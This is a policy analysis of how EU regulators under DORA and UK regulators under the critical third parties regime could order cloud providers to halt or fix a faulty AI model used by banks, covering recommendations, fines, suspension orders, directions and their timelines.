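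The change would be visible if the bank listed each model's developer as a subcontractor. That is difficult when the bank buys finished software that contains another developer's model, and the supplier may change that model. A register can include only what the bank knows, and the 2026 UK survey suggests that banks often know little. Only a low share of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party systems, and Wraight reported that 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting them. In addition, 54% had difficulty applying their usual model controls to vendors' models.

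Both regimes try to trace suppliers further down the chain. In the EU, a contract must state whether the provider may subcontract a service that supports a critical function. Before signing, the financial firm must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it, or its competent authority, from monitoring the work properly. The Lead Overseer can ask designated providers about their current and planned subcontractors.

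The UK puts more of this work on the provider, which must map the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service, and how they connect, within 12 months of designation. The regulators expect the provider to update the map at least once a year and after any significant change, and to identify single points of failure. They give AI models as one example of what the map may include. The final rules also widened the range of suppliers that count as key, according to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Publish Final Rules for Critical Third Parties*.

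Once finished, these maps could show overseers which services would fail together if one developer withdrew its model. The first four UK companies have until July 2027 to finish theirs, and the November group until about November 2027. The regulators don't expect a provider to rewrite its existing contracts with key suppliers until those contracts next come up for renewal or revision. An agreement signed before designation may therefore give a cloud company little right to ask how a developer tests its models. The regulators also recognise that a cloud company that has this information may have to protect a supplier's confidential details when sharing it.

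Overseers also have trouble getting information directly from a developer outside the cloud company's group. The UK regulators' ordinary information powers cover a provider's group, controllers, managers and employees, but not an independent developer whose model the provider sells. UK investigators can question outsiders, but only once something suggests that somebody has broken the regime's rules. In the EU, the Lead Overseer can interview an outsider only with that person's consent. In the first hours of a fault, both sets of overseers would mostly hear the developer's explanation through the cloud company.

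### What would happen if the service stopped

For each systemic service, a UK provider must set a limit on tolerable disruption, using at least one time-based measure, and share that limit with the firms that use the service. It then runs scenario tests to show that it could stay within the limit during a severe but plausible disruption, and the regulators look closely at how it chose the scenarios. The provider must also write an incident playbook covering how it would respond and how it would keep firms and regulators informed. It has 12 months from designation to finish the first version and carry out an exercise, and must repeat the exercise every two years. The regulators want a representative sample of customers to take part, and may observe.

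In the EU, much of the evidence comes from the financial firms. A firm that relies on an outside service for a critical function must have a plan to stop using the service without disrupting its business. It must test the plan, identify alternatives and have measures to keep operating if the service fails or gets worse. Its contract must also require the provider to keep supplying the service during a transition period. Competent authorities can at least ask to see the plans, though how well banks' fallbacks would work for AI is a separate question.

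Most of this preparation is for accidents. An exercise typically starts with a failure and measures how quickly the provider can restore service. If an overseer halted an AI service, its servers could be working perfectly, but the service would stay off until someone had corrected the model, which might take weeks. Suppose a provider has set a limit of two days' disruption for a fraud-checking service and has shown in tests that it can always recover within one. An overseer would learn from this that a halt of a few hours is probably bearable, but would learn almost nothing about the effects of a halt that lasted into a third week.

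The UK regulators suggest that providers test the insolvency of a key supplier, which could include a model developer closing permanently. They also review how a provider would support its customers if it ended a service for good, using both real and hypothetical examples. These reviews would give a better idea than a standard outage test of how firms would cope with a long halt, particularly if the regulators asked for a scenario in which an AI model disappeared.

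Effects between firms are harder to test. If fifty banks lost the same model at the same time, many of them would turn to the same alternative, and its supplier might not have the computing capacity to serve them all, so a plan that was sensible for one bank could still fail. The UK regulators count a shortage of spare capacity among the reasons to designate a provider, and they warn that firms' responses to an incident can have unexpected consequences elsewhere in the financial system. They would need to compare many firms' plans to know whether such effects were likely.

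Financial overseers' biggest blind spot is a provider's customers outside finance. A model that banks use to read loan documents may also help a hospital write patient letters or a council answer housing enquiries. Overseers have no register of these other users, so they rely heavily on the provider for information about them. Under DORA, a provider has 15 days after receiving its draft yearly oversight plan to explain the likely effect on customers outside finance. It has another opportunity to do so, lasting 30 days, before the Lead Overseer issues recommendations. The Lead Overseer must try to minimise disruption to those customers.

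The provider knows its customers outside finance better than anyone, but it would lose revenue from a halt and so has a strong incentive to emphasise the harm to them. The EU provides some check on this by allowing an authority that supervises the same company under general cybersecurity law to join the Oversight Forum as an observer. UK regulators may share information with non-financial authorities and invite them to watch exercises, but they let the provider decide whether its playbook covers customers outside finance.

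### Staff, fees and published findings

The European authorities need a separate examination team for each of the 19 designated providers, drawn from their own staff and those of competent authorities. DORA sets no minimum team size. It requires members to have expertise in technology and operational risk but doesn't mention AI, so a team could meet the requirement without anyone who had tested a language model. The Oversight Forum can consult independent experts, and Lead Overseers can ask the European Central Bank or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for technical advice.

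The designated providers pay for this oversight through fees, which must cover all of the Lead Overseer's necessary costs, including the examination teams, and be proportionate to each provider's turnover. In principle, the European authorities can therefore hire AI specialists without asking taxpayers or banks for money. The competent authorities still have to find the staff, whom they also need to supervise banks.

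UK regulators haven't settled how to charge providers for oversight. On 24 November 2026, more than four months after they began overseeing the first four companies, they asked for views on the principles, the fee model and the basis for calculating fees. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported that responses are due by 19 January 2027. The regulators have asked designated providers, and companies that think they might be next, for figures on their income from systemic services. Those figures could also give a rough measure of how much finance spends on each service. If AI developers answered, the regulators would have an early sign of which ones were becoming important.

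Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the overseers are learning. In the EU, the Lead Overseer sends its recommendations to the provider and to the competent authorities of the firms it serves. It publicly names a provider that doesn't respond or gives an inadequate reason for refusing to follow a recommendation, but even then it can withhold details that might harm the financial system. The European authorities also report every year to the EU's institutions on how oversight is working.

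UK regulators review each provider annually and then write to it about the risks that concern them most. They spend the first year mainly learning about the company. A typical cycle lasts 12 months, so the first reviews of the July group should come around mid-2027.

### What regulators could see on 20 October 2025

The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 tested how much regulators could find out quickly. A fault in the company's Northern Virginia data centre region disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day, and customers of UK banks including Lloyds and Halifax had trouble using their accounts. Amazon later traced the fault to an automated system that manages the internet addresses of one of its database services.

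Neither the EU nor the UK had designated any providers at that point, so Amazon had no duty as a designated provider to tell financial overseers what had gone wrong or how long the repair would take. Regulators could follow its public updates or ask the banks what it was telling them.

Overseers were better placed to know which firms depended on Amazon, at least in the EU. The European authorities were using firms' registers to choose which providers to designate, so they could look up which firms had contracts with Amazon. But a list of contracts wouldn't have shown which firms were about to have problems. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions relied on Northern Virginia, so a bank that kept its data in London or Ireland could still be affected. DORA requires contracts to name the places where a provider delivers services and processes data, but a customer has little chance of spotting a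 dependency inside the provider's own systems. The effects on the public became clear only as banks reported trouble and customers complained.

Regulators would find out more today. In the UK, Amazon would have to send them a series of reports on an incident affecting a systemic service. They could share these with the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and authorities abroad. For a major disruption, they could invoke the Authorities' Response Framework, under which the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA coordinate their decisions. But they might still lack a map showing the link to Virginia, because Amazon has until July 2027 to produce one.

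In the EU, incident information reaches the Lead Overseer less directly. Providers report incidents to their financial customers, the customers report major incidents to their competent authorities, and those authorities exchange information with the Lead Overseer. The Lead Overseer assesses how promptly a provider reports to its customers, and can also demand Amazon's own incident reports.

An outage is the easiest failure to notice, because the service stops and customers complain within minutes. If a shared AI model began rejecting slightly too many loan applications, every system would still appear to be working. The provider can't report an incident until somebody notices the error, and the first to notice might be a bank comparing its refusals with last month's.

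## What EU overseers can order

DORA does not let any authority order a designated provider to switch off an AI service. The Lead Overseer can only recommend changes, and the provider may refuse if it explains why. A competent authority can order the financial firms it supervises to stop using the service, but only as a last resort and normally after several months. DORA sets out these powers in Articles 33, 35, 42 and 50.

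Suppose a designated cloud company sells a model that reads documents, and banks across the EU use it to check mortgage applications. An update makes the model misread payslips. The Lead Overseer confirms the fault and wants the company to restore the previous version.

### What a Lead Overseer can recommend

Article 35 of the European Union's regulation lets the Lead Overseer make recommendations about how a provider manages its technology risks. These can cover security and quality, "in particular in relation to the roll-out of patches, updates," and a recommendation to restore an earlier version of a model fits this fairly easily. They can also cover the provider's plans to subcontract and the terms on which it sells its services, where these terms could create a single point of failure.

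The Lead Overseer can also recommend that a provider not sign up a new subcontractor. It can do this only if the subcontractor is based outside the EU, the work concerns financial firms' critical or important functions, and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk to those firms or to financial stability. This power could matter if a cloud company planned to add an American developer's model to its service, assuming the developer counts as a subcontractor. It would not apply to a model the company already sells.

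The list of possible recommendations does not include stopping a whole service. It only gives examples, so a Lead Overseer might still try to recommend stopping one. But the Lead Overseer would have to reconcile this with its duty to minimise disruption to customers outside finance, which is difficult if the model is working properly for them.

The Lead Overseer first sends the provider draft recommendations, and the provider has 30 days to comment. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) then link each recommendation to a specific finding and set a priority and a timetable, according to their *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), which has no legal force of its own. They expect simpler fixes to take three to six months and complex ones up to one or two years. That pace might suit a data centre that needs a second power supply, but it is too slow for a model that is turning down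 mortgage applicants today.

The overseers may also state only the result they want and leave the method to the cloud company, which might then correct the new version instead of restoring the old one.

The provider then has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendation. If it agrees, it sends a remediation plan with deadlines. The Lead Overseer can ask for interim and final progress reports, according to the preamble to a supplementary EU regulation reproduced by Springlex (2025), an unofficial online edition of EU financial law. If the provider refuses, it must give reasons. If the Lead Overseer finds them convincing, it can amend the recommendation or close the matter. This makes some sense, because the company's engineers may know that the old version has a worse fault.

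If the provider gives no answer or an inadequate one, the Lead Overseer must publish the provider's name and the type of non-compliance, unless doing so would disproportionately harm the parties or endanger financial markets. The Lead Overseer has no further power to make the provider follow the recommendation.

### What the daily fines enforce

DORA does allow fines, which it calls periodic penalty payments. They apply when a provider fails to comply with any of the following:

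- a request for information
- an investigation or inspection
- a request for a report on what it has done about a recommendation.

That list doesn't include the recommendations themselves. In the payslip example, the Lead Overseer could fine the company for refusing to report on its repairs, but apparently not for making no repairs and truthfully saying so.

The cap is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, for each day of non-compliance. For a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros a year, the sum is:

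- average daily turnover: 100 billion ÷ 365 = about 274 million euros
- maximum daily fine: 1% of that, or about 2.74 million euros
- maximum over six months: 2.74 million × 182 days = about 500 million euros.

The fines must stop after six months, even if the provider still hasn't complied, so the total cannot exceed about half a percent of annual turnover. Article 35 refers to the provider's turnover but does not specify whether that includes the rest of its corporate group. If only a European subsidiary's turnover counted, and that was 10 billion euros a year, the maximum would be about 50 million euros.

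After at least 30 days, the Lead Overseer must fine a provider that has not complied, but it chooses the amount. It considers how serious and deliberate the non-compliance is and how far the company has cooperated. It must first hear the company and let it see the file. National courts can enforce payment. DORA makes foreign providers open an EU subsidiary partly so that these fines can be collected, according to a recital (part of the law's explanatory preamble) reprinted in Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022).

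If a provider opposes an inspection, the Lead Overseer must also warn it that competent authorities may require its financial customers to end their contracts. For a large cloud company, losing European banks as customers would probably do more harm than the fines.

### Orders to stop using a service

Competent authorities first inform financial firms of the risks that the Lead Overseer has identified, and the firms must take these risks into account when managing their suppliers. In the payslip example, one bank might have staff check every payslip by hand, while another might switch to a different model. If the authority thinks a bank has done too little, it notifies the bank that an order may follow.

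The authority can then order the bank to stop using all or part of the service until the provider has dealt with the risks. If necessary, it can make the bank end the contract.

A suspension order binds the bank. The provider has to cooperate with the banks affected, but it can go on running the model, so a hospital or shop that uses it would be unaffected. Even the widest suspension order is therefore narrower than a blanket halt. An authority could also suspend only the reading of payslips and leave banks free to use the same model for other documents. DORA is a reasonably good legal basis for a targeted halt within finance.

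Stopping the model across EU finance would take many orders. The European Central Bank decides for the largest euro area banks, and national authorities decide for smaller banks, insurers, funds and payment companies. The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, according to DORA's preamble, though only some would use any one model. Authorities could reach different conclusions about the same fault, so a bank in one country might have to drop the model while a competitor across the border kept it.

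Under DORA, if a provider rejects a recommendation in a way that could harm many firms, and authorities' separate warnings have not produced a consistent response, the Lead Overseer can send the authorities its opinion on what to do. The opinion is neither binding nor public.

It is less clear whether the Lead Overseer can block an order. Under Article 33, once the Lead Overseer has adopted its annual oversight plans, competent authorities may take measures concerning a designated provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. A recital reprinted in Springlex's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022) adds that authorities should agree any measures with the Lead Overseer in advance. A suspension order is addressed to a bank, but it also concerns the provider. The ESAs' *Joint Guidelines on the oversight cooperation and information exchange* (2024) call for the Lead Overseer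 to assess how a planned order would affect the provider, but describe that assessment as non-binding. This suggests that the ESAs think the final decision belongs to the competent authority.

### What an authority must weigh first

Before ordering a suspension, the authority must consider how serious the remaining risk is, how long the provider has failed to deal with it, and how deliberate that failure was. It must also consider whether the provider's behaviour has revealed serious weaknesses in its controls or made a financial crime possible. It may consult the authority that supervises the provider under general cybersecurity law.

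The authority must also consider whether suspension would threaten the continuity of the bank's business despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption. It must then give the bank enough time to change its contracts and carry out its exit plan. DORA sets no limit on that time.

This duty protects customers from a sudden stop, but it makes the order weakest where the faulty model does the most damage. A bank that uses the model for a few applications a week could stop immediately, while one that uses it for every mortgage application may need months to replace it and would misjudge far more applicants in the meantime. The authority could shorten the wait by suspending only the payslip function, provided the bank has enough staff to do that work by hand.

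Much depends on how well banks have prepared. Anneli Tuominen, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reports that some banks are behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for business continuity. The ECB is pressing them to close the gaps and will check through on-site inspections (Tuominen 2026, *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks*).

### How long an order would take

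DORA gives no total time for getting from a fault to a suspension order, but most of the steps have their own limits.

| Step | Time allowed | What it can overlap with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider comments on the draft recommendation | 30 days | The Lead Overseer's three months |
| Lead Overseer adopts the recommendation | Up to 3 months after an investigation or inspection ends | The provider's comments |
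| Provider accepts or explains its refusal | Up to 60 days | Authorities' warnings and notices to banks |
| Lead Overseer assesses the effect of a planned order | 10 working days, or as fast as possible if urgent | The provider's reply |
| Bank responds to the authority's notice | 60 days, on one reading | The provider's reply |
| Bank leaves the service | As long as the authority thinks necessary | Possibly the notice period |

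If each step took its full time and started only when the previous one had finished, the bank would receive an order about 225 days (more than seven months) after the investigation ended. It would then have time to leave the provider.

Authorities could go faster by warning banks on the day they receive the recommendation, which they get at the same time as the provider. Article 42 does not require them to wait for the provider's reply first. If the Lead Overseer adopted the recommendation as soon as the 30-day comment period ended, and the two 60-day periods ran at the same time, an order could follow in a little over three months. The Lead Overseer might also be able to skip a formal investigation, since the ESAs count their regular monitoring of a provider among the examinations that can lead to recommendations.

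The order is harder to issue early than the notice. The authority has to weigh how seriously the provider has failed to comply, which it can hardly do until the provider has replied or missed its deadline. Article 42 also ties this assessment to the provider's reports on its remedies. A provider that accepted the recommendation but carried it out slowly could therefore delay an order for some time, because each progress report would make its failure look less serious.

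The last 60 days are the most uncertain part of the timeline. If a bank has no suitable contractual arrangements to deal with the risk, Article 42(4) requires the authority to notify it that an order may follow. The article sets a period of 60 calendar days from when the bank receives the notice, but it is unclear what has to happen in that time. It can mean that the bank has 60 days to fix its contracts before the authority can act, or that the authority may issue its order at any time during the 60 days, even a few days after the notice.

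The first reading seems more natural, because there is little point in warning a bank about its contracts without giving it time to change them. The ESAs' guidelines somewhat support the second, as they refer to authorities that intend to adopt an "urgent decision" and don't mention a 60-day wait. They also let the Lead Overseer shorten timelines when prompt action is needed, but this applies to periods set in the guidelines, such as the 10 working days, and guidelines cannot override the periods in DORA.

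Even if the rules are read to allow the fastest action, the provider has 30 days to comment on the draft recommendation. An order would therefore take at least a month unless the provider responded early, and a provider that cooperative would probably have already withdrawn the faulty version.

### A possible shortcut through Article 50

Article 50 gives competent authorities general powers to deal with breaches of DORA. They can order whoever is responsible to stop, require "the temporary or permanent cessation of any practice or conduct" they consider contrary to the regulation, and take any type of measure to keep financial firms compliant. The article doesn't require 60 days' notice or a recommendation. An authority could also use it against a bank that buys a model directly from a developer that isn't on the EU's list of designated providers.

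Competent authorities can order a halt only when someone has broken DORA, and because they supervise financial firms, in practice that means the bank. If a bank used the payslip model for a critical function without a tested plan to stop using it, the authority could order it to stop until it had one. A bank with a good contract, a tested exit plan and a careful record of the fault may have broken no rule, even though the model is still wrong. A supervisor who wanted to act within a day would therefore have a stronger case against badly run banks than against well-run ones using the same faulty model.

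Once the Lead Overseer has issued a recommendation, firms must take the risks it identifies into account. A bank that ignored them would be in breach, and the authority might then be able to act under Article 50 as well as Article 42. The bank could object that Article 42 provides a procedure for this situation, with a notice and a last-resort test, and that the authority can't use Article 50 to avoid it. Article 42 leaves room for that argument because it provides for suspension orders "in accordance with Article 50" without explaining how the two articles fit together.

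An authority would also have to give reasons for its decision and allow an appeal. Its exact powers depend on national law, and in some countries it may need to apply to a court. Article 50 offers a faster way to act against a particular bank that has neglected its duties, but it is poorly suited to stopping a model at every bank that uses it, because the authority would have to show a breach at each one.

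### Use of the powers so far

The EU framework has been fully operational only since January 2026, according to Tuominen. In July 2026, the law firm PwC Legal (2026) wrote that the ESAs had not yet taken any enforcement action against a designated provider. It expected the real test to come when Lead Overseers issue recommendations that force firms across the sector to rewrite their contracts.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the overseers were using their softer powers. Recommendations are confidential, and a provider that follows one need never be named publicly. Normally, only a refusal or a fine would become public, and not always. The authority shares a suspension order with the Oversight Forum's members, but Article 42 does not require it to announce the order. The absence of public cases could equally mean that providers are doing what the overseers ask or that the overseers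 have asked for very little.

### Whether oversight has enough force without binding orders

Critics can point out that the Lead Overseer can fine a company for hiding a problem, but not for refusing to follow a recommendation to fix it. Soon after the first designations, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list of designated providers included some EU subsidiaries.

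The threat of suspension may also become less believable as firms depend more on their providers. Cloud services rose from about 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, according to Tuominen. An authority is unlikely to order banks to stop using a cloud company if it knows they can't function without it, and the company knows this too. The problem is smaller for AI models as long as banks use them mostly for support work, but it will grow if banks come to rely on one model for payments or lending.

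The case for the present design is that providers care about keeping their customers. The ESAs expect the prospect of being named in public to encourage companies to take recommendations seriously. A public notice would give banks' risk managers a reason to question the provider and give its competitors a sales argument. Some providers also adapted before anybody could oversee them. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) records that a speaker from a large cloud company told a seminar in March 2026 that the company had started rolling out contract terms based on DORA in 2024, and described its contact with the oversight team as constructive. The speaker had an obvious interest in saying so, and also asked overseers to focus on results rather than prescribe specific measures.

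There is better evidence that regulators can put pressure on suppliers through the firms they license. Dmitrij Senko, a senior risk manager quoted in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, said the German regulator BaFin had clarified that a single cloud is not enough under DORA, and that firms need a second cloud or their own machines as a fallback. A firm with a working fallback can leave its supplier, which makes a later suspension order less disruptive and the threat of one more credible.

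EU authorities already apply the same method to AI, including models from developers that are not designated. In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI models. The ECB then wrote to the chief executives of significant euro area banks, requiring action plans by the autumn for strengthening their systems and managing AI-related risk, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. On 31 July, the ESAs called for a consistent supervisory approach to technology risk from these models. The law firm Goodwin, in its briefing *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), tells AI companies to expect financial customers to adjust their resilience measures and contract requirements to the risk. An AI developer that no EU overseer can inspect may still have to accept new terms because its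 bank customers need them.

Publicity and pressure through banks probably work well enough when the problem will last for months and fixing it costs the provider less than losing customers would. They are much less convincing when a fault does its damage within days, because the formal steps will have barely begun and a fix depends on the provider choosing to act. They are also much less convincing when the provider honestly disagrees about the remedy. It can refuse, give its reasons and accept the publicity, and the authorities can then only decide whether the risk is bad enough to make their own banks stop using the service. A binding order to repair the model would often be better than leaving it alone or suspending it, but DORA doesn't provide for one.

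If a Lead Overseer announced that a widely used AI model had an uncorrected fault, many banks might stop using it in the same week, without the transition time that a suspension order would give them. The Lead Overseer can withhold a notice that would endanger markets, but it then gives up its main means of persuasion in the most serious cases.

The European Commission must review DORA by 17 January 2028. The review must cover, among other topics, the power to recommend against foreign subcontractors and the rule that foreign providers open an EU subsidiary. It doesn't have to cover how binding other recommendations are, though the Commission may add that topic. Eurofi reports that an official at the March seminar asked whether cyber supervision might eventually need a central EU structure, as bank and anti-money-laundering supervision did.

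## What UK regulators can order

Unlike EU overseers, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can each issue a binding direction requiring a designated provider to do something or stop doing it. The provider need not have broken any rule, and the direction can take effect the same day. The regulators can also bar a provider from serving the financial sector by publishing a prohibition notice, but only after a breach and only if the bar won't threaten the financial system. These powers are in Chapter 3C of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, mostly in sections 312M to 312U.

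Suppose again that a designated cloud company updates its document-reading model and the new version misreads payslips. This time, British lenders are using it to check mortgage applications.

### Standing rules

Section 312M lets each regulator make rules it considers necessary or expedient for its objectives. The Bank's objective is financial stability. The PRA's main objectives are the safety and soundness of the firms it regulates and the protection of insurance policyholders. The FCA's are consumer protection, the integrity of the financial system and competition. The rules can impose duties on providers only "in connection with the provision of services" to financial firms, payment companies and market infrastructure.

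The most relevant rule for the payslip fault is the duty to test and approve changes to a systemic service. A cloud company that released the update without testing it has broken that rule. If the company tested the update carefully but missed the fault, it may not have broken any rule, so regulators might not be able to use a prohibition notice against it, even though the harm to mortgage applicants is the same.

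The regulators normally consult before making a new rule. Amendments in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* let the Bank skip this step if the delay would harm financial stability. But a direction to the company would be a simpler way to deal with one faulty model.

### How a direction works

Under section 312N, a regulator can direct a designated provider to do or refrain from "anything specified in the direction" if this appears necessary or expedient for advancing any of the regulator's objectives. "Expedient" is closer to "useful" than to "essential", so the threshold is low. The direction can specify how and by when the provider must act, and can last for a fixed period or until the regulator revokes it.

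In the payslip case, a regulator could order a targeted halt, requiring the company to restore the previous version or turn off payslip reading for lenders. It could also order a blanket halt, requiring the company to switch off the whole model. The same wording would cover an order to keep a service running.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The regulator consults the other two regulators.
2. It gives the provider a written notice containing the direction, the reasons for it and the reasons for its timing.
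3. The direction takes effect immediately or on a stated date if the regulator reasonably considers that timing necessary. Otherwise it waits until the matter is no longer open to review, which roughly means until the time for an appeal has passed or any appeal has ended.
4. The provider can object to the regulator within the period set in the notice. It can also refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the regulators.
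5. After considering any objections, the regulator confirms, replaces or drops the direction.

A provider can delay an ordinary direction for a long time by appealing, but it has to comply with an immediate direction first and contest it afterwards.

The duty to consult in section 312U has no minimum period and gives the other regulators no veto, so a phone call might be enough in an emergency. The three regulators also have a general duty to coordinate. They can relax it when it would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must still consult before using a power. They must publish a memorandum on how they coordinate and review it every year.

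A direction is less useful when the cloud company sells an independent developer's model. The regulator could tell the cloud company to stop offering the model to lenders, but it could not direct the developer to repair it. If the developer had already withdrawn the old version, the cloud company might be unable to restore it.

### Who is liable for the damage a direction causes

A provider that switches off a service at a regulator's direction may be breaking its contracts. Section 312N protects it from claims for damages only if the direction's purpose is to resolve or reduce a threat to "the stability or integrity of the UK financial system." The direction must state both that purpose and the immunity.

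If the FCA told the cloud company to turn off payslip reading because lenders were wrongly rejecting applicants, the FCA's purpose might be only consumer protection, and the company would then have no immunity under this section. A lender left with a backlog of applications could sue, and the company would have to rely on its contract or the general law to excuse it for obeying a legal order. If the same fault were distorting lending across the market, the FCA could more plausibly describe it as a threat to the financial system, and the immunity would apply.

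Even then, the immunity has several gaps:

- It covers only what the provider does "in accordance with the direction". If the regulator orders the company to switch off payslip reading and the company switches off the whole model, the immunity may not cover the extra disruption.
- It covers the designated company and its officers and staff. The section doesn't mention other companies in the group, one of which may actually run the model.
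- It covers damages. A customer might still be able to end its contract or ask for its fees back.
- It doesn't cover action in bad faith, or action that breaches section 6(1) of the Human Rights Act.

Foreign customers might also sue a cloud company in their own courts. A German court hearing a hospital's claim under a German contract, for example, might not apply a British immunity. The company may therefore have good legal reasons to prefer a narrow direction, or one that excludes foreign customers.

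### Prohibition notices

Section 312R applies once a regulator considers that a designated provider has broken a requirement under the regime. The regulator can then publish a notice that does any of the following:

- stops the provider from serving financial firms, or from taking on new ones
- stops financial firms from using the provider, or from signing new contracts with it
- attaches conditions or limits to the services.

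The notice can set different terms for different services and types of firm. *The Bank of England's approach to enforcement* (2024), which also covers the PRA, gives the example of restricting one service until the provider resolves the regulator's concerns. In the payslip case, a notice could stop lenders from using the model for income checks without restricting its other uses.

Before issuing a notice, the regulator must be satisfied that action against the provider is appropriate, that it would help advance the regulator's objectives, and that it "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system." The Treasury designates a company because losing its services could threaten stability or confidence, so a notice abruptly ending all of them could hardly meet the last condition.

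A prohibition notice is more realistic if it covers only new contracts or a service that firms can easily replace, or if it gives firms enough time to move. The Bank and the PRA say they will consider whether other providers are available and whether firms need a transitional period.

The procedure is also much slower than for a direction. The regulator has to send a warning notice to the provider and the financial firms concerned, and later a decision notice. If the provider contests the case, it goes to the Bank's Enforcement Decision Making Committee, whose members come from outside the Bank. Even a provider that wants to settle would usually get about 28 days' notice before about 28 days of settlement talks, a total of about eight weeks, not counting the investigation.

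Both the provider and the firms affected by a prohibition notice can refer it to the Tribunal, but only the provider can refer a direction. A lender that needed the old service to keep running would probably have to challenge a direction by asking the High Court to review the regulator's decision.

### Why only one power has a stability test

The law requires a regulator to be satisfied that a punishment won't threaten the financial system, but doesn't expressly require this for a direction. If stopping a vital AI service would be too dangerous for a regulator to use a prohibition notice, it could still direct the provider to stop the service by the end of the day.

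There is a reasonable case for this difference. Punishment can nearly always wait, so regulators have time to check its side effects. A direction may be the only way to stop a fault that is already spreading, and stability may be at risk whether or not the regulator gives one. If a shared model started sending payments to the wrong accounts, stopping it could block genuine payments, and leaving it on could lose customers' money. A regulator that had to be satisfied that its order posed no threat to stability might never be able to act.

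The regulators' objectives also provide some protection. The Bank can use the power only to advance financial stability, so it would have trouble justifying a direction that it expected to make the system less stable overall. The objectives constrain the FCA less, because it could issue a direction to protect consumers or promote competition. It would have to consult the Bank and the PRA, but it could lawfully proceed over their objections as long as its decision was reasonable. The Tribunal could review the decision afterwards, but an immediate halt would already have caused damage by then.

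A better test for directions would require the regulator to compare the risks of acting and not acting. The regulator could still order a halt in an emergency, but it would have to show that it had considered the firms for which the service was working.

### No power to fine the provider

Chapter 3C does not let the regulators fine a designated provider. The Bank's list of enforcement decisions against such providers includes public censure, prohibitions, conditions and restitution (repaying profits or losses caused by a breach), but no financial penalty. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, also contrasts the UK regime with DORA, saying UK regulators rely on directions, censure and restrictions on services rather than fines.

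If a prohibition notice barred a licensed bank from using a service and the bank kept using it, the bank would breach the Act itself. The regulators can fine licensed firms, so they could fine the bank, but not the cloud company that kept supplying it.

If a provider ignored a direction, the regulators could publicly censure it or start work on a prohibition notice. The faster option would be to ask a court for an injunction. Under section 380 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the court can stop a breach that is likely to continue and order the company to put it right. It can make the same order against anyone else knowingly concerned in the breach, which could include another company in the group. A company that disobeyed the court could be punished for contempt, including with a fine. The FCA's *ENFG App 1 FSMA and other powers* (2025) says the FCA would broadly consider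 whether an injunction was the most effective way to deal with its concerns.

### When the regulators say they would act

According to the Bank of England's description of the oversight approach, the regulators look to providers to cooperate but may use formal powers early and "not merely as a last resort." When deciding whether to do so, they are likely to consider how confident they are that the provider will respond without being forced to, and how much risk it poses to the financial system. They also warn providers not to treat their dealings with regulators as a negotiation. Their example of a direction is an order to fix a risk that could cause harm.

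Under this policy, regulators are much more willing to use compulsory powers than under the EU's, where a suspension order is a last resort. But the policy does not explain when they would order a provider to stop a service, how they would choose between a targeted and a blanket halt, or what evidence they would need.

They have published much more about punishment. The Act requires a policy statement on censure and prohibition notices but not on directions. The Bank's enforcement document therefore has a 28-page annex on cases against designated providers. The factors it lists include:

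- how serious the breach was and whether anyone lost money
- how quickly the provider reported it and put it right
- how far the provider was responsible, including where it shares responsibility for security and resilience with its customers
- what other regulators, in the UK or abroad, are doing about it.

The Bank and the PRA also undertake to consider whether each case needs more technical expertise and, if so, to commission it. This would help with AI, where a regulator may need a specialist to judge whether the provider's testing was adequate. The same undertaking would help even more with a direction, because the regulator would have less time to investigate.

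### Whether a direction could affect customers outside finance

It is unclear whether a regulator could direct a provider to stop serving hospitals or shops. Section 312M limits rules to services for finance, but section 312N, on directions, has no matching limit. In *Get ready principles based regulation is coming to some tech firms*, the law firm Linklaters interprets the power of direction as applying to a provider's entire business. It interprets the power to place conditions on a provider after a breach the same way, and section 312R supports this by referring to conditions on "any services".

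The narrower reading relies on the regime's purpose. The Bank of England's overview page describes the regulators' powers as connected with the systemic services that providers supply to financial firms, and HSF Kramer describes the regulators' role as limited to overseeing those services. A regulator must also be advancing its own objectives, which concern finance, and stopping a hospital from using an AI service to write patient letters would not help mortgage applicants.

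How far a financial regulator's order could reach beyond finance probably depends on whether the provider can switch off the service for some customers and not others. If it can turn off payslip reading for lenders alone, an order that also covered shops would be hard to justify. If every customer uses the same version of the model and the provider can only switch it off for everyone, the regulator could argue that the wider halt was necessary to protect finance.

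Chapter 3C doesn't expressly require regulators to consider customers outside finance when they give a direction. They must still act reasonably and respect human rights, so they couldn't simply ignore a hospital that they knew relied on the model. But the chapter doesn't require them to find out whether customers outside finance rely on the model.

### Companies based in Ireland and Luxembourg

The Amazon company designated in the UK is based in Luxembourg, and the Microsoft and Google companies are based in Ireland. A direction binds a designated company under UK law wherever it is based. Enforcing it abroad is harder because a British court order has no automatic force in Ireland or Luxembourg, and a local court might refuse to enforce another country's regulatory decision.

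The designated company may also not control the model. The regulators can demand information from the rest of its group, but they can direct only the company that the Treasury has named. If the designated company is Irish and an American affiliate runs the model, the regulator would have to direct the Irish company to stop supplying the model or to get the affiliate to change it. The Irish company can stop selling the model to British lenders, but it may not be able to make its parent restore an earlier version.

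In practice, these companies have strong reasons to obey because they earn money from British customers, and many have British staff and property that a court could reach. The regulators could also act within the UK by issuing a prohibition notice to the banks, but that would require a breach and be subject to the stability test. So the threat behind a direction is weakest for the services that finance depends on most, unless a court is willing to intervene.

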